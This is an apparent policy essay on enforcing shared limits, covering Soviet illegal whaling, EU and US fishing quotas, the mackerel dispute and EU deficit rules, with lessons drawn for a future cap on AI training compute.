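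Besides better pay and waiting periods, governments can train officials in-house. Wei and colleagues propose that governments also fund independent researchers outside industry. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and Mätzler reports that it has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

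## Whaling quotas checked by national inspectors

After the Second World War, Antarctic whaling had a single catch limit covering all countries. Hunting beyond it was illegal, and each government's own officials checked its ships. Fifteen states signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in December 1946, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC), made up of the member states, set the limit for each season. The Soviet Union, a member, killed nearly 180,000 more whales than it reported.

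### One total for every fleet

The IWC counted the catch in "blue whale units". The unit dated from 1931, when it was meant to limit whale oil production. One blue whale counted the same as 2 fin whales, 2.5 humpbacks or 6 sei whales because they yielded about the same amount of oil. A fleet that killed 100 blue, 400 fin and 600 sei whales used 100 + 200 + 100 = 400 units. Whalers could fill the limit with whichever species they met, however rare it was. Blue whales were already depleted before the war, but each one still yielded as much oil as six sei whales.

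The convention forbade the IWC from dividing the total into national shares, so fleets raced to catch as much as possible before the season closed. IWC members nicknamed this contest the "Whaling Olympics". The five main whaling states eventually negotiated shares outside the IWC and applied them from 1962.

Other rules protected certain species, such as right whales, and banned the killing of calves, nursing females and whales below a minimum length. To enforce these rules, the convention required a national inspector on every factory ship, a large vessel where crews cut up whales killed by smaller catcher boats. The IWC had no inspectors of its own and no procedure by which one state could report another's violations. A state could also exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days.

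### How the true catch came to light

In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists that the Soviet Union had whaled illegally for decades. The evidence survived because the Soviet authorities sent false figures abroad but kept accurate ones for their own research and administration, although some internal production reports also contained false figures. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes the system using secret reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. For each whale, crews and scientists recorded the species, sex, length and place of capture on a form called a "passport". The rules required them to destroy these forms within months, but the biologist Dmitriy Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, a complete record of 15 years' whaling by one fleet, the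 *Yuriy Dolgorukiy*. Researchers later found internal reports from other fleets in a state archive in Vladivostok.

Comparing these records with the official Soviet reports, Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and that 178,726 of them went unreported. (The species table in their paper adds up to about 1,600 fewer on both counts.) The second number is a net figure, because the Soviet Union also reported thousands of fin and sei whales that it had not caught, probably in part to account for the oil from protected species. Their Antarctic figures for 1946 to 1986 include these:

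| Species | Reported | Killed | Killed for each one reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 | 842 |
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 18 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 3.6 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 1.8 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 1.6 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 0.8 |

The IWC cut the Antarctic humpback season to three days in 1952. In two seasons between 1959 and 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks there. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand, which hunted the same populations, ran out of whales and closed.

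### Why the inspectors did not stop it

The ministry that ran the Soviet fleets also appointed and paid the inspectors. State planners set each fleet a production target, and everyone on board earned a bonus of 25 percent of salary for meeting it, or 60 percent for exceeding it by a fifth. Inspectors received every type of bonus, including some that the ship's scientists did not get. A good season usually raised the next target. For example, after the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet beat its 1961–62 target of 128,500 tons by about 13,400, the ministry asked for 138,150. The inspectors therefore worked for a government that wanted the whales, and they shared in the proceeds themselves.

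In 1967 the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet described their main task as "assisting with fulfilment of the State plan targets" and reducing violations. The fleet had killed 126 protected right whales that September to make up for a poor August, and the inspectors noted that it would have missed its yearly target if it had obeyed the rules. Inspectors and an officer called the engineer of whaling also falsified the catch records, deleting calves and protected species or replacing them with legal whales. They might record a blue whale as a fin whale, or a right whale as two humpbacks.

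Some inspectors did try to enforce the rules. In 1968 one of them cabled Moscow that the *Vladivostok* fleet was killing protected bowhead whales, and after two more weeks of hunting the ministry ordered the captain to stop. The same inspector's report lists 869 whales taken illegally but only 91 fines, which the ministry imposed on 21 people for a total of 1,540 roubles. In terms of the condition for compliance (p × q × F > g), the inspector was detecting violations, but q, the chance that a detected violation was punished, was only about 0.1. F was also tiny, since the average offender paid 73 roubles, around 2 percent of a typical whaler's yearly salary, while the bonus for meeting the target was worth 25 percent.

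The *Dalniy Vostok* inspectors had a similar experience that year. They banned the hunting of undersized sperm whales, and Moscow told them to cooperate with the captain so that the fleet would meet its target. Later a senior official cabled that the illegal catches were unacceptable, while two others suggested adding 12,000 tons to the target. The inspectors used the senior official's telegram to issue strict warnings, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. They could stop illegal whaling when someone powerful supported them, but the support did not last, and the fleet went back to killing undersized whales.

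The Soviet authorities classified all true catch data, including reports in which their own biologists warned that stocks were collapsing, so no one else could act on what the inspectors knew. Norwegians sailed on the factory ship *Slava* for its first two Antarctic seasons, and Ivashchenko and colleagues date the start of its illegal catches to the third, after the Norwegians had left. This timing suggests that having outsiders on board might have made a difference.

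Japanese fleets falsified their reports too, so Soviet central planning cannot be the whole explanation. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2016) compares the lengths that Japan reported for female sperm whales with Tormosov's records from the same southern waters. The legal minimum was 11.6 metres, which few females reach. Of the 5,536 females that the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* killed before 1972, 2.8 percent were long enough. Japan reported 98.1 percent of its 5,799 as legal and placed 88.5 percent of them between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, a distribution not found in any natural population.

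### What other governments suspected

Other whaling nations had good reasons to suspect the Soviet Union. It accepted a 20 percent share of the Antarctic catch, which two fleets could easily have taken, and then increased its Antarctic fleets from two to four. At meetings in Norway in 1960, participants argued that Soviet delegates voted for strict limits because they had no intention of obeying them. The IWC asked three independent scientists to assess whale stocks, and they found the Soviet data so odd that they left most of it out of their analysis.

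Nobody made a formal accusation at the IWC. The Norwegians feared that the Soviet Union would leave and that no agreement would survive. A government might hesitate for the same reason to accuse a rival of breaking a compute cap, even if it had grounds for suspicion, such as the rival building far more computing capacity than its legal training runs needed.

### The International Observer Scheme

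Norway proposed in the mid-1950s that whaling ships should carry foreign observers. The IWC did not put the idea on its formal agenda until 1957. The proposal then stalled while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention because of the dispute over national shares. Soviet delegates first said that observers were pointless until every whaling state was a member. They later asked for observers from communist countries only, and then for a larger share of the catch before the scheme could begin. The IWC agreed draft rules in 1963, but the agreement expired in 1966 without coming into operation. Japan also contributed to the delay. The members accepted a scheme in 1971, and it started in 1972.

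At a meeting in Moscow in 1961, Soviet officials heard that 60 percent of their Antarctic fleets' catch broke the rules. Scientists on the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* expected the fleets to lose all of this catch if international inspection began, so the Soviet Union benefited from the delay. In each of the last four seasons before the scheme, its Antarctic fleets took between 2,134 and 2,674 blue whale units, plus thousands of sperm whales, against a quota of less than 1,000 units.

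Large-scale illegal whaling by the Soviet Union ended in 1972, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham. Catch reports also seem to have become more honest. In southern waters, the share of female sperm whales that Japan reported as 11.6 metres or longer fell from 98.1 to 9.1 percent. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) reports a similar drop in the North Pacific and shows that the IWC's Soviet figures for 1973 and 1974 match the secret internal ones.

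This evidence shows that the earlier Japanese figures were false, but it is weaker evidence that observers made whalers honest. The IWC lowered the minimum length for sperm whales to 9.2 metres in the same year, so a crew that caught a 10-metre female no longer needed to exaggerate her length. It also replaced the blue whale unit in the Antarctic with separate limits for each species. The *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* killed about 1,040 female sperm whales a year after 1972, up from about 460 before. The lower minimum had presumably made many of these catches legal, so some of the improvement in compliance probably came from the looser rule.

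The observers also overlooked violations, sometimes deliberately. Japan and the Soviet Union supplied observers for each other's fleets. Those on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. A 2009 paper by the Soviet whale biologist Yuri Mikhalev and two co-authors, summarised by Ivashchenko and colleagues, describes how the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet reported three small minke whales as two larger ones. When an illegal whale was due on deck, officers might invite the observer to a cabin for food and a good deal of vodka while the crew cut it up, which could take only about half an hour. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

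Seventeen is far fewer than the thousands in earlier years, so even compromised observers were probably much better than none. But exchanging observers works badly when both sides profit from the same breach. Rivals who fear each other's violations have more reason to look closely, as Brazil and Argentina did when they later exchanged nuclear inspectors.

Observers without a commercial interest had trouble seeing the catch. The United States sent two biologists to Japanese coastal stations between 1976 and 1986. Both spoke fluent Japanese, but their supervisor complained that the whalers lied about when catches would arrive and sent the biologists to stations hundreds of miles away. He thought they were lucky to see half of the landings in a season. To be useful, outside inspectors of data centres would need a right of access that the host could not quietly obstruct, and enough staff to work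 nights.

### False reports or a quota that was too high

Even with honest reporting, fleets could legally kill more whales than scientists advised. In 1958, when the Antarctic limit was about 15,000 units, the IWC's scientists suggested 10,000. The convention did not bind members to a scientific ceiling on catches, and states with expensive fleets preferred to wait for more certainty. The Netherlands even proposed an increase to 16,000.

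In the 1962–63 season, the limit was 15,000 units, of which the Soviet share was 3,000. Soviet fleets actually took 4,353. All countries together took 12,844, which was below the limit even with the Soviet excess included. If the Soviet Union had kept to its share, the total would have been about 11,490, still well above the 9,000 that the IWC allowed the following season and the 4,500 it allowed two years after that.

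The Soviet Union reported killing more fin whales, the main target of the 1950s, than it actually did, so hidden Soviet catches cannot explain their decline. The legal quota seems to have been the main cause of most of the Antarctic collapse, measured in whale oil.

By contrast, the rules gave humpbacks and right whales strong protection on paper. Legal whaling had already reduced both, but unreported catches from 1959 to 1961 caused the final collapse of the humpback populations off eastern Australia and Oceania. In the eastern North Pacific, Soviet whalers probably killed most of the remaining right whales, and a 2011 estimate put the population there at about 30.

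False reports also led the IWC to set worse rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of female sperm whales and reported many of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length to shift the hunt towards females, even though females were the ones being overhunted. Under a compute cap, a developer that understated the compute used to train a strong model could make algorithms appear to be improving faster than they were. A regulator that adjusted the cap for algorithmic progress would then tighten it too far for the firms that had reported honestly.

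## Fishing quotas set by those who fish

Sea fisheries, like Antarctic whaling, usually work under a total allowable catch, the weight of one fish stock that all boats together may take in a year. For the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, recommends a figure for each stock. Governments then set the total and divide it.

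In the European Union, each country's share of the catch is fixed, and ministers bargain over the total. In the United States, scientists cap the total, and councils that include many fishers decide how to use what the cap allows. The countries that catch north-east Atlantic mackerel have often agreed on a total but not on how to divide it. In each case, some of the people who decide gain from a larger catch, but the results have differed a good deal.

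### Ministers who gain by raising the total

EU fisheries ministers set most of the next year's catch limits each December, on a proposal from the European Commission. National authorities then inspect the boats and count the landings. Each member state gets a nearly fixed percentage of the catch limit for each stock, based on its historical catches, so a minister who wants more fish for the home fleet usually has to get the limit raised for everyone.

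Suppose scientists advise a catch of 10,000 tonnes for a stock in which one country holds a 20 percent share. If ministers agree on 12,000 tonnes, that country gets 400 tonnes more, and every other country that shares the stock gains too. No country loses until the stock shrinks. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said that the arguments "are not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

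In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) measured how far the totals exceeded the advice. They collected about 3,000 decisions from 2001 to 2015 and could compare about half with a figure from ICES. On average, ministers exceeded the advice by 471,490 tonnes a year, or 20 percent. The excess fell from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015, but about seven in ten totals were above the advice throughout the period.

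The method counts a total below the advice as an excess of zero, so cautious decisions do not offset generous ones. It also weights stocks by tonnage, and six species, including blue whiting, mackerel and herring, account for about 80 percent of the excess. The EU shares some of these stocks with countries such as Norway and Iceland. The excess averaged 24 percent for stocks in which outsiders held more than a third and 19 percent for the rest, so bargaining with outsiders explains only part of it.

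Spain and Portugal's quotas exceeded the scientific advice by the largest percentage, 37 percent. Their quotas would also have fallen most if ministers had followed the advice, by an average of 23 and 24 percent a year. Across the member states, the size of the advised cut accounts for a little over half of the variation in excess quota. Ministers seem to have departed furthest from the advice where it required the largest cuts. Carpenter and colleagues point out that this can become a cycle, because exceeding the advice delays the stock's recovery and scientists then recommend another cut.

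Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because ministers negotiate in private and the areas ICES advises on do not always match the areas the EU sets quotas for. The researchers asked the Commission how it converts the advice for one set of areas into quotas for the other, and did not get an answer.

A 2013 reform committed the EU to fishing all stocks at sustainable levels by 2020. Recent decisions have been mixed. According to SeafoodSource's *ICES boosts North Sea herring catch advice*, the EU, Norway and the United Kingdom set a total of 328,556 tonnes for North Sea herring in 2026, when ICES had advised 287,772. The total was 14 percent above the advice.

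In October 2026 ministers agreed the Baltic catch totals for 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* reports that they followed the scientific advice on sprat and raised the total for central Baltic herring by 71 percent, which was still below the advice. The two cod stocks and western herring are in such poor condition that boats may keep only what they catch by accident. Ministers refused to cut these allowances, although the Commission had proposed reductions of 88, 51 and 45 percent, according to 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r*. The tonnages are small (266 tonnes for western cod), and the Commission's proposals can differ from the scientific advice. Still, ministers probably find it easier to follow scientists when they recommend an increase.

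Governments revising a compute cap would be in much the same position as these ministers, because raising the cap would help every country with a leading developer at the same time.

### Repaying overfished quota

The EU also has a largely automatic penalty for a state whose boats exceed its quota. Under a 2009 regulation, the Commission deducts the excess from the state's quota in later years without a vote by ministers. It multiplies the excess by a factor that rises with the size of the overrun, up to 2 when the overrun is more than half the quota.

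In 2010 Spain exceeded one of its mackerel quotas by 19,621 tonnes. The Commission applied the factor of 2 and ordered a deduction of 39,242 tonnes, spread over the years 2011 to 2015. Spain challenged the decision in the EU's General Court and lost in 2014. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) shows that Spain's mackerel catch fell from 52,737 tonnes in 2010 to 18,725 in 2011. Closer inspection may have contributed to the fall, but the penalty evidently had some effect.

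In the compliance condition (p × q × F > g), such a deduction brings q, the chance that someone acts on a known breach, close to 1. It raises p, the chance of detection, by less because the Commission relies mainly on catch figures from national authorities. A state that does not look for an excess may never have to repay it. In Spain's case, the Commission later found an even larger overrun, from 2009, and did not order repayment until 2013. That repayment was to be spread over about ten years, which made each year's deduction easier to bear. Under-reporting was once common in this fishery, and ICES suspects so much of it before 2000 that its mackerel assessment gives the earlier catches very little weight.

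A deduction also needs a future quota to deduct from, so it would suit an international agreement that gave each state an annual computation budget. A cap on the size of individual training runs gives states no such budget, and a developer that had exceeded the cap once might have little need to do so again soon.

### A scientific ceiling in the United States

Since 1976, eight regional councils have drawn up the rules for fishing in American federal waters. Their voting members include state officials, a federal official, and people whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints from lists from state governors. Most of the appointees have come from commercial or recreational fishing. They must disclose their financial interests and may not vote on measures that would affect those interests especially strongly, but otherwise they help regulate their own industry. The federal agency NOAA Fisheries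 reviews the councils' plans and puts them into effect.

For three decades the councils could depart from the scientific advice they received on catches. By the 1990s fishing pressure on many stocks was too high. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a critique by the environmental group Ocean Conservancy, reports that commercial fishing revenue fell from $9.3 billion in 1988 to $5.3 billion in 2002, in 2024 dollars. Federal regulators sometimes approved overly optimistic quotas. In 2000 an appeals court rejected a quota for summer flounder because, on the government's own estimate, it had only an 18 percent chance of meeting its conservation target.

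Congress changed this in December 2006 by passing an amendment to the main fisheries law, the Magnuson-Stevens Act. Each council must now set annual catch limits no higher than its scientific and statistical committee recommends. If boats exceed a limit, the council and NOAA Fisheries must respond, for example by closing the season early or lowering the next year's limit. Congress gave the councils until 2010 to introduce limits for stocks where overfishing was under way and until 2011 for most others.

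Suppose the committee recommends at most 1,000 tonnes. The council may choose 900 but not 1,100, and it may split the catch equally between commercial boats and anglers or give one group 70 percent. A commercial fisher on the council who wants another 50 tonnes below the ceiling must take them from someone else, who is probably also represented there, whereas EU ministers face no such opponent when they raise a total.

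A council that wants larger catches can influence the recommended ceiling somewhat, but only in advance and through a general policy. It appoints the members of its own scientific committee, who must be government employees, academics or other independent experts. It also decides how much risk of overfishing to accept, up to a probability of 50 percent.

### What happened to American stocks

American law distinguishes between overfishing, which means the yearly catch rate is too high, and an overfished stock, whose population is too small. A stock can remain overfished for years after overfishing has stopped.

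At the end of 2007, before the new limits applied, about 17 percent of the stocks whose catch rate scientists could judge were subject to overfishing. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 6 percent (23 of 372), according to NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*, the most recent annual report. The share of overfished stocks fell less, from about 24 percent to 16 percent (42 of 263). Boats stayed within the annual limit for about 91 percent of stocks in 2024.

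The number of overfished stocks has gone up and down. New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018) put it at 35, and National Fisherman's *NOAA's 2023 Status of Stocks highlights successful management* put it at 47 for 2023. Some of these changes come from scientists assessing stocks they could not judge before. NOAA Fisheries counts 51 stocks that recovered fully between 2000 and 2024, and Ocean Conservancy counts 52 as of 2025. But Ocean Conservancy also cites a NOAA analysis in which 65 percent of stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling populations. Catch limits control only fishing, and warmer water or several poor breeding years can keep a stock small.

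It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the 2006 amendment. Congress had required plans to rebuild overfished stocks since 1996, and the number of stocks subject to overfishing might have kept falling without the new ceiling. The best available comparison concerns this older requirement. The economists Eyal Frank and Kimberly Oremus compared depleted American stocks with similarly depleted European ones, which had no such rule, and found that the American stocks grew by about 50 percent relative to the European ones. Catches and revenue also recovered. Part of the study period falls after 2006, so the ceiling may have contributed, but the comparison does not separate the two reforms. The clearest evidence for the ceiling itself is that overfishing, which it directly restricts, fell by much more than the share of overfished stocks.

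The ceiling also depends on the government's willingness to pay for science. Of the 522 stocks that NOAA Fisheries manages, the overfishing status of 150 was unknown at the end of 2024. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) criticized staff dismissals, delayed contracts and late decisions, some of which allowed fishing above sustainable levels. The agency published its report on 2024 well after the usual spring date. A government that wants larger catches can weaken the limits without asking Congress to change the law.

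### Mackerel and the quotas that did not add up

Mackerel migrate through the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, and Russian boats catch them on the high seas. In the late 2000s the fish moved north and west in large numbers. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Iceland and the Faroes wanted shares that reflected where the fish now were, while the EU and Norway preferred shares based on past catches. There have been no internationally agreed quotas since 2010.

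The quotas for 2025 are a good example of the result. In October 2024 all six coastal parties met in London and agreed that catches in the following year should be 576,958 tonnes, exactly the figure that ICES had advised. The joint record, which the European Commission published, left the question of shares to a later meeting. Governments then declared their own quotas, which came to 760,714 tonnes, including some unused quota from the year before. That was 183,756 tonnes, or 32 percent, above the total they had just accepted. The preceding years look similar in the figures from ICES:

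| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Quotas above advice | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 41% | 1,082,656 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 49% | 1,046,702 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 52% | 1,056,526 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 34% | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 32% | 755,143 (estimate) |

Since 2010 catches have exceeded the advice by 39 percent on average. Most of this excess did not require cheating, because the national quotas together exceeded the advice. Boats could stay within their quotas, and national inspectors could enforce them honestly, while the fleet as a whole took far too much. Better inspection would therefore not have helped much.

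In September 2025 ICES estimated that the spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) had fallen to about 2.74 million tonnes, below the 3.07 million tonne limit under which it considers reproduction at risk. It advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70 percent.

Overfishing may not have been the main reason for the decline. Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug, two researchers quoted by FiskerForum, attribute the fall between 2013 and 2022 mainly to another cause, though they add that fleets also fished the stock more heavily than ICES recommended. ICES describes the stock's recent productivity as low. But low productivity is a reason to fish less, and the governments had no arrangement for sharing a reduction in catch.

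### Choosing among scientific numbers

In November 2025 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, ended its annual meeting without setting a total catch for mackerel. A month later the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands made their own deal, which set a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gave them 79.45 percent of it, or about 237,600 tonnes (UK Government, *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations*, 2025). Their quotas alone were 36 percent above the total ICES had advised for all countries.

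The figure of 299,010 also came from ICES, which listed it as an alternative in the same advice. It was the catch that the usual formula gave for a stock of this size. According to PelAC (2026), an EU advisory council that includes the fishing industry, the difference came from an assumption about how many young fish would join the stock. One group of ICES scientists had based this assumption on the years since 2014, but the group that drafted the advice asked to use the years since 2017 instead, when fewer young fish had survived. That change reduced the advised catch by 42 percent.

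ICES put the chance that the stock would still be below its limit in 2027 at 50 percent with the lower catch and 57 percent with the higher one. Even with no fishing, the chance would have been 39 percent. The four governments could argue that the lower catch meant giving up a lot of fish for a small reduction in risk. Their choice was defensible, but it also suited their fleets. A compute cap would leave even more room for such choices, since estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by much more than 42 percent. An agreement that tied the cap to "the scientific estimate" would need to specify whose estimate and by what method.

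The deal left out the EU and Greenland. Europêche, the association of the EU fishing industry, complained that it rewarded countries for setting themselves inflated quotas in earlier years. The complaint has some merit, because basing shares on recent catches gives each government a reason to catch more while the talks continue. Governments negotiating shares of a computing budget would have the same reason to build data centres before the shares are agreed.

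The European Commission reported that by February 2026 the coastal states' quotas added up to about 108 percent of the total. If that total is the 299,010 tonnes, the quotas come to about 323,000 tonnes. Russia later set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which brings the sum to about 390,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised catch. The EU shares some of the blame because its own quota is part of the 108 percent, although it had at first set only a preliminary limit based on the lower advice.

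### The talks in 2026

Another round of talks on shares failed in March 2026. The governments found it easier to act against Russia because it was outside the four-party deal and had few allies in the talks. In June NEAFC's other members limited the Russian mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, and agreed not to refuel Russian boats that exceeded the limit or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also planned to close their ports to such boats, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*. Russia objected, but the measures do not depend on Russian inspectors because the other countries control the ports and the fuel. Countries that make AI chips would have similar leverage over a state that ignored a compute cap.

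ICES then more than doubled its recommended catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, because the spawning stock had risen above a critical threshold, as Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reports. A single year's revision is weak evidence of whether the earlier warning was exaggerated, even though it followed a year in which governments had set quotas at about twice the advised level. ICES had cautioned in 2025 that more than 40 percent of the breeding stock it forecast for 2027 would be young fish whose numbers it had assumed rather than measured.

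In November 2026 NEAFC adopted the new figure by majority vote, with Russia against. The decision sets aside 1,765 tonnes for Russia and provides for sanctions if it takes more, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. In December the Faroe Islands granted Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel in an exchange that gives Faroese boats more cod and haddock in the Barents Sea, as Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* reports. The Faroes kept their bans on two Russian shipping companies, but the exchange illustrates how a government enforcing a limit against another usually wants something else from it too.

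The coastal states still had no complete agreement on shares in early December. In October they had also accepted the scientific totals for blue whiting and herring without agreeing how to divide them. Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* reports a Marine Stewardship Council calculation that catches of these two species and mackerel exceeded the scientific advice by about 7.5 million tonnes over ten years. All the region's fisheries for the three species have lost the council's sustainability certificate. A group of 58 companies that buy or process the fish has so far pressed for a deal without success.

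### Whether fishers should help set the limits

One good reason to give fishers a say is that they know things scientists learn late or never, such as where the fish have moved and which rules boats can easily evade. Another is that regulators depend on them for data. After the failed NEAFC meeting of November 2025, the EU industry complained in Baird Maritime's *Europeche stresses fresh approach needed to shared fisheries management in Northeast Atlantic* that nobody could be certain Russia would submit its catch figures, which the scientists need.

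Fishers and their governments also have a legitimate interest in the outcome. A sudden closure can ruin a port, and biological evidence alone cannot determine how much hardship a faster recovery is worth. In June 2026 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroes asked ICES to test several rules for rebuilding the mackerel stock, so that they could balance its recovery against social and economic effects (ICES, *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, 2026). It seems reasonable for ICES to test the rules and for governments to choose one, provided that they choose before they know what quota it will give them.

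Elinor Ostrom's research on self-governed resources suggests that people may also be more willing to obey a limit they helped to set. American fisheries have stayed within 91 percent of their catch limits, which is consistent with this, but there is no similar set of fisheries where limits are set without industry members to compare them with.

But a fisher with a loan on a boat has to make this year's payment, and may not be in business when the stock recovers. People who will fish in 20 years have no vote on today's quota. Fishers' knowledge of the fishery does not correct for this short-term bias, and may even help them find a respectable argument for a higher quota. The EU figures suggest the pressure for higher quotas is strongest for the stocks in most trouble, where a mistake does the most harm.

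Separating the decision on the total catch from the decision on how to divide it removes much of the conflict of interest. Fishers' knowledge of ports, gear and seasons is most useful for dividing the catch, and their interest does the most harm when they set the total. But the American ceiling binds the fishery councils because Congress has authority over them. ICES can only advise, and no legislature has authority over the countries that fish for mackerel. States adopting a compute cap would have to agree to accept a limit set by a technical body before any of them knew how much it would restrict their own developers.

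Even then, a cap on individual training runs would give developers less reason to report each other than the American system gives fishing crews. When a catch limit is fixed, one boat's excess leaves less for the others, whereas a developer that exceeds a cap on training runs does not reduce what its rivals may legally train. Rivals might report the breach to protect their market position, but they might also prefer to exceed the cap themselves. A fixed annual budget of computation would give them a more direct interest in catching each other, although states would first have to agree on shares, an issue that has divided the mackerel countries since 2010.

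## The European Union's limit on budget deficits

Governments in the European Union may run a budget deficit of at most 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. If that value is €500 billion, the government may borrow up to €15 billion that year. The limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added detailed rules for enforcing it. Most of these governments were about to share a currency, so heavy borrowing by one could cause financial trouble for the others while its own voters benefited from the spending.

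Finance ministers cannot easily raise the deficit limit the way fisheries ministers could raise the total allowable catch each December, because the limit of 3 percent of GDP is set in a protocol to the EU treaties. It has not changed in over thirty years. Governments that wanted to borrow more have instead reported false figures, declined to punish each other, or agreed on exceptions.

### Ministers voting on one another

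Twice a year, national statistics offices report their government's deficit to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. If the deficit is too high, the European Commission can propose an excessive deficit procedure, but the member states' finance ministers decide in the Council whether to open one. They set a deadline for correcting the deficit. If the country does too little, they can declare that it has not taken effective action and, if it uses the euro, eventually fine it. Ministers cannot vote on their own country's case but do vote on all the others, so a minister who expects to break the limit next year has a reason to be lenient with a colleague who broke it this year.

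Germany and France, the two largest economies in the euro area, were the Pact's first serious test. Germany had pressed for the Pact in the 1990s, but the Commission reported on its deficit in November 2002 and on France's in April 2003, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*. A year after the German report, the Commission concluded that neither country had done enough and asked the Council to move both a step closer to fines. Each country could vote on the other's case, and on 25 November 2003 the Commission's proposals failed to get the required majority. The ministers then passed their own text, which welcomed the two countries' promise to bring their deficits below 3 percent in 2005 and suspended the proceedings, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*.

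The Commission sued the Council and partly won. In its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the Court declined to annul the ministers' failure to act, because without a majority they had made no decision that could be annulled. It did annul the text they had adopted instead. The Council could not set the rules aside and follow an "alternative procedure", as Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004) puts it. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines.

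The ruling let the Commission try again, but it put off any new recommendation until the autumn, according to *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (King, 2004). Neither country ever paid a fine. In 2005 governments changed the Pact to take more account of recessions, a reform that *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020) traces to this dispute. Both countries had reported their own excess deficits, so in the compliance condition (p × q × F > g), the chance of detection, p, was 1, but the chance of a penalty for a known breach, q, was 0.

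### Greece's deficit for 2009

In spring 2009 the Greek government told Eurostat to expect a deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for that year. In October a newly elected government raised the forecast to 12.5 percent. Eurostat put the deficit at 13.6 percent in April 2010 and at 15.4 percent that November, about four times the first figure.

Some of the increase came from an ordinary forecasting error in a deep recession, and some from a decision to count loss-making public companies as part of the government. But a Commission investigation in January 2010 found deliberate misreporting too. The Greek statistics office belonged to the finance ministry, much as the Soviet whaling inspectors belonged to the ministry that ran the fleets.

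Eurostat had already caught Greece understating its deficits in 2004. The Commission then asked for stronger powers to check national accounts, but governments agreed only to a weak version. They gave Eurostat access to the underlying accounts of public bodies in 2010, after investors had stopped lending to Greece, forcing the other euro countries to rescue it. Greece also made its statistics office independent. The new head, Andreas Georgiou, produced the deficit figure of 15.4 percent, which Eurostat accepted. In 2017 a Greek court gave him a suspended sentence for sending the figure without his board's approval. Eurostat could not protect him from his own state, and national officials who measure compliance honestly may need such protection.

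Since 2011 the Commission has also been able to investigate suspected manipulation of statistics and recommend a fine of up to 0.2 percent of GDP, but the Council makes the final decision, according to the legislative database Parltrack. The Council fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had hidden health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over the debts of the state of Salzburg. Spain's fine was less than 1 percent of the maximum. Ministers probably found these cases easier because the facts were clear, the breach was in the past, and a regional government was to blame.

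### A fine that stands unless ministers reject it

After the Greek crisis, the EU tried to take the decision on fines away from ministers who might need the same leniency later. Under a 2011 law, *Sanctions in the corrective part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the Commission had to recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP within 20 days of a Council finding that a euro country had not taken effective action. The fine would stand unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within 10 days, a procedure called reverse qualified majority voting.

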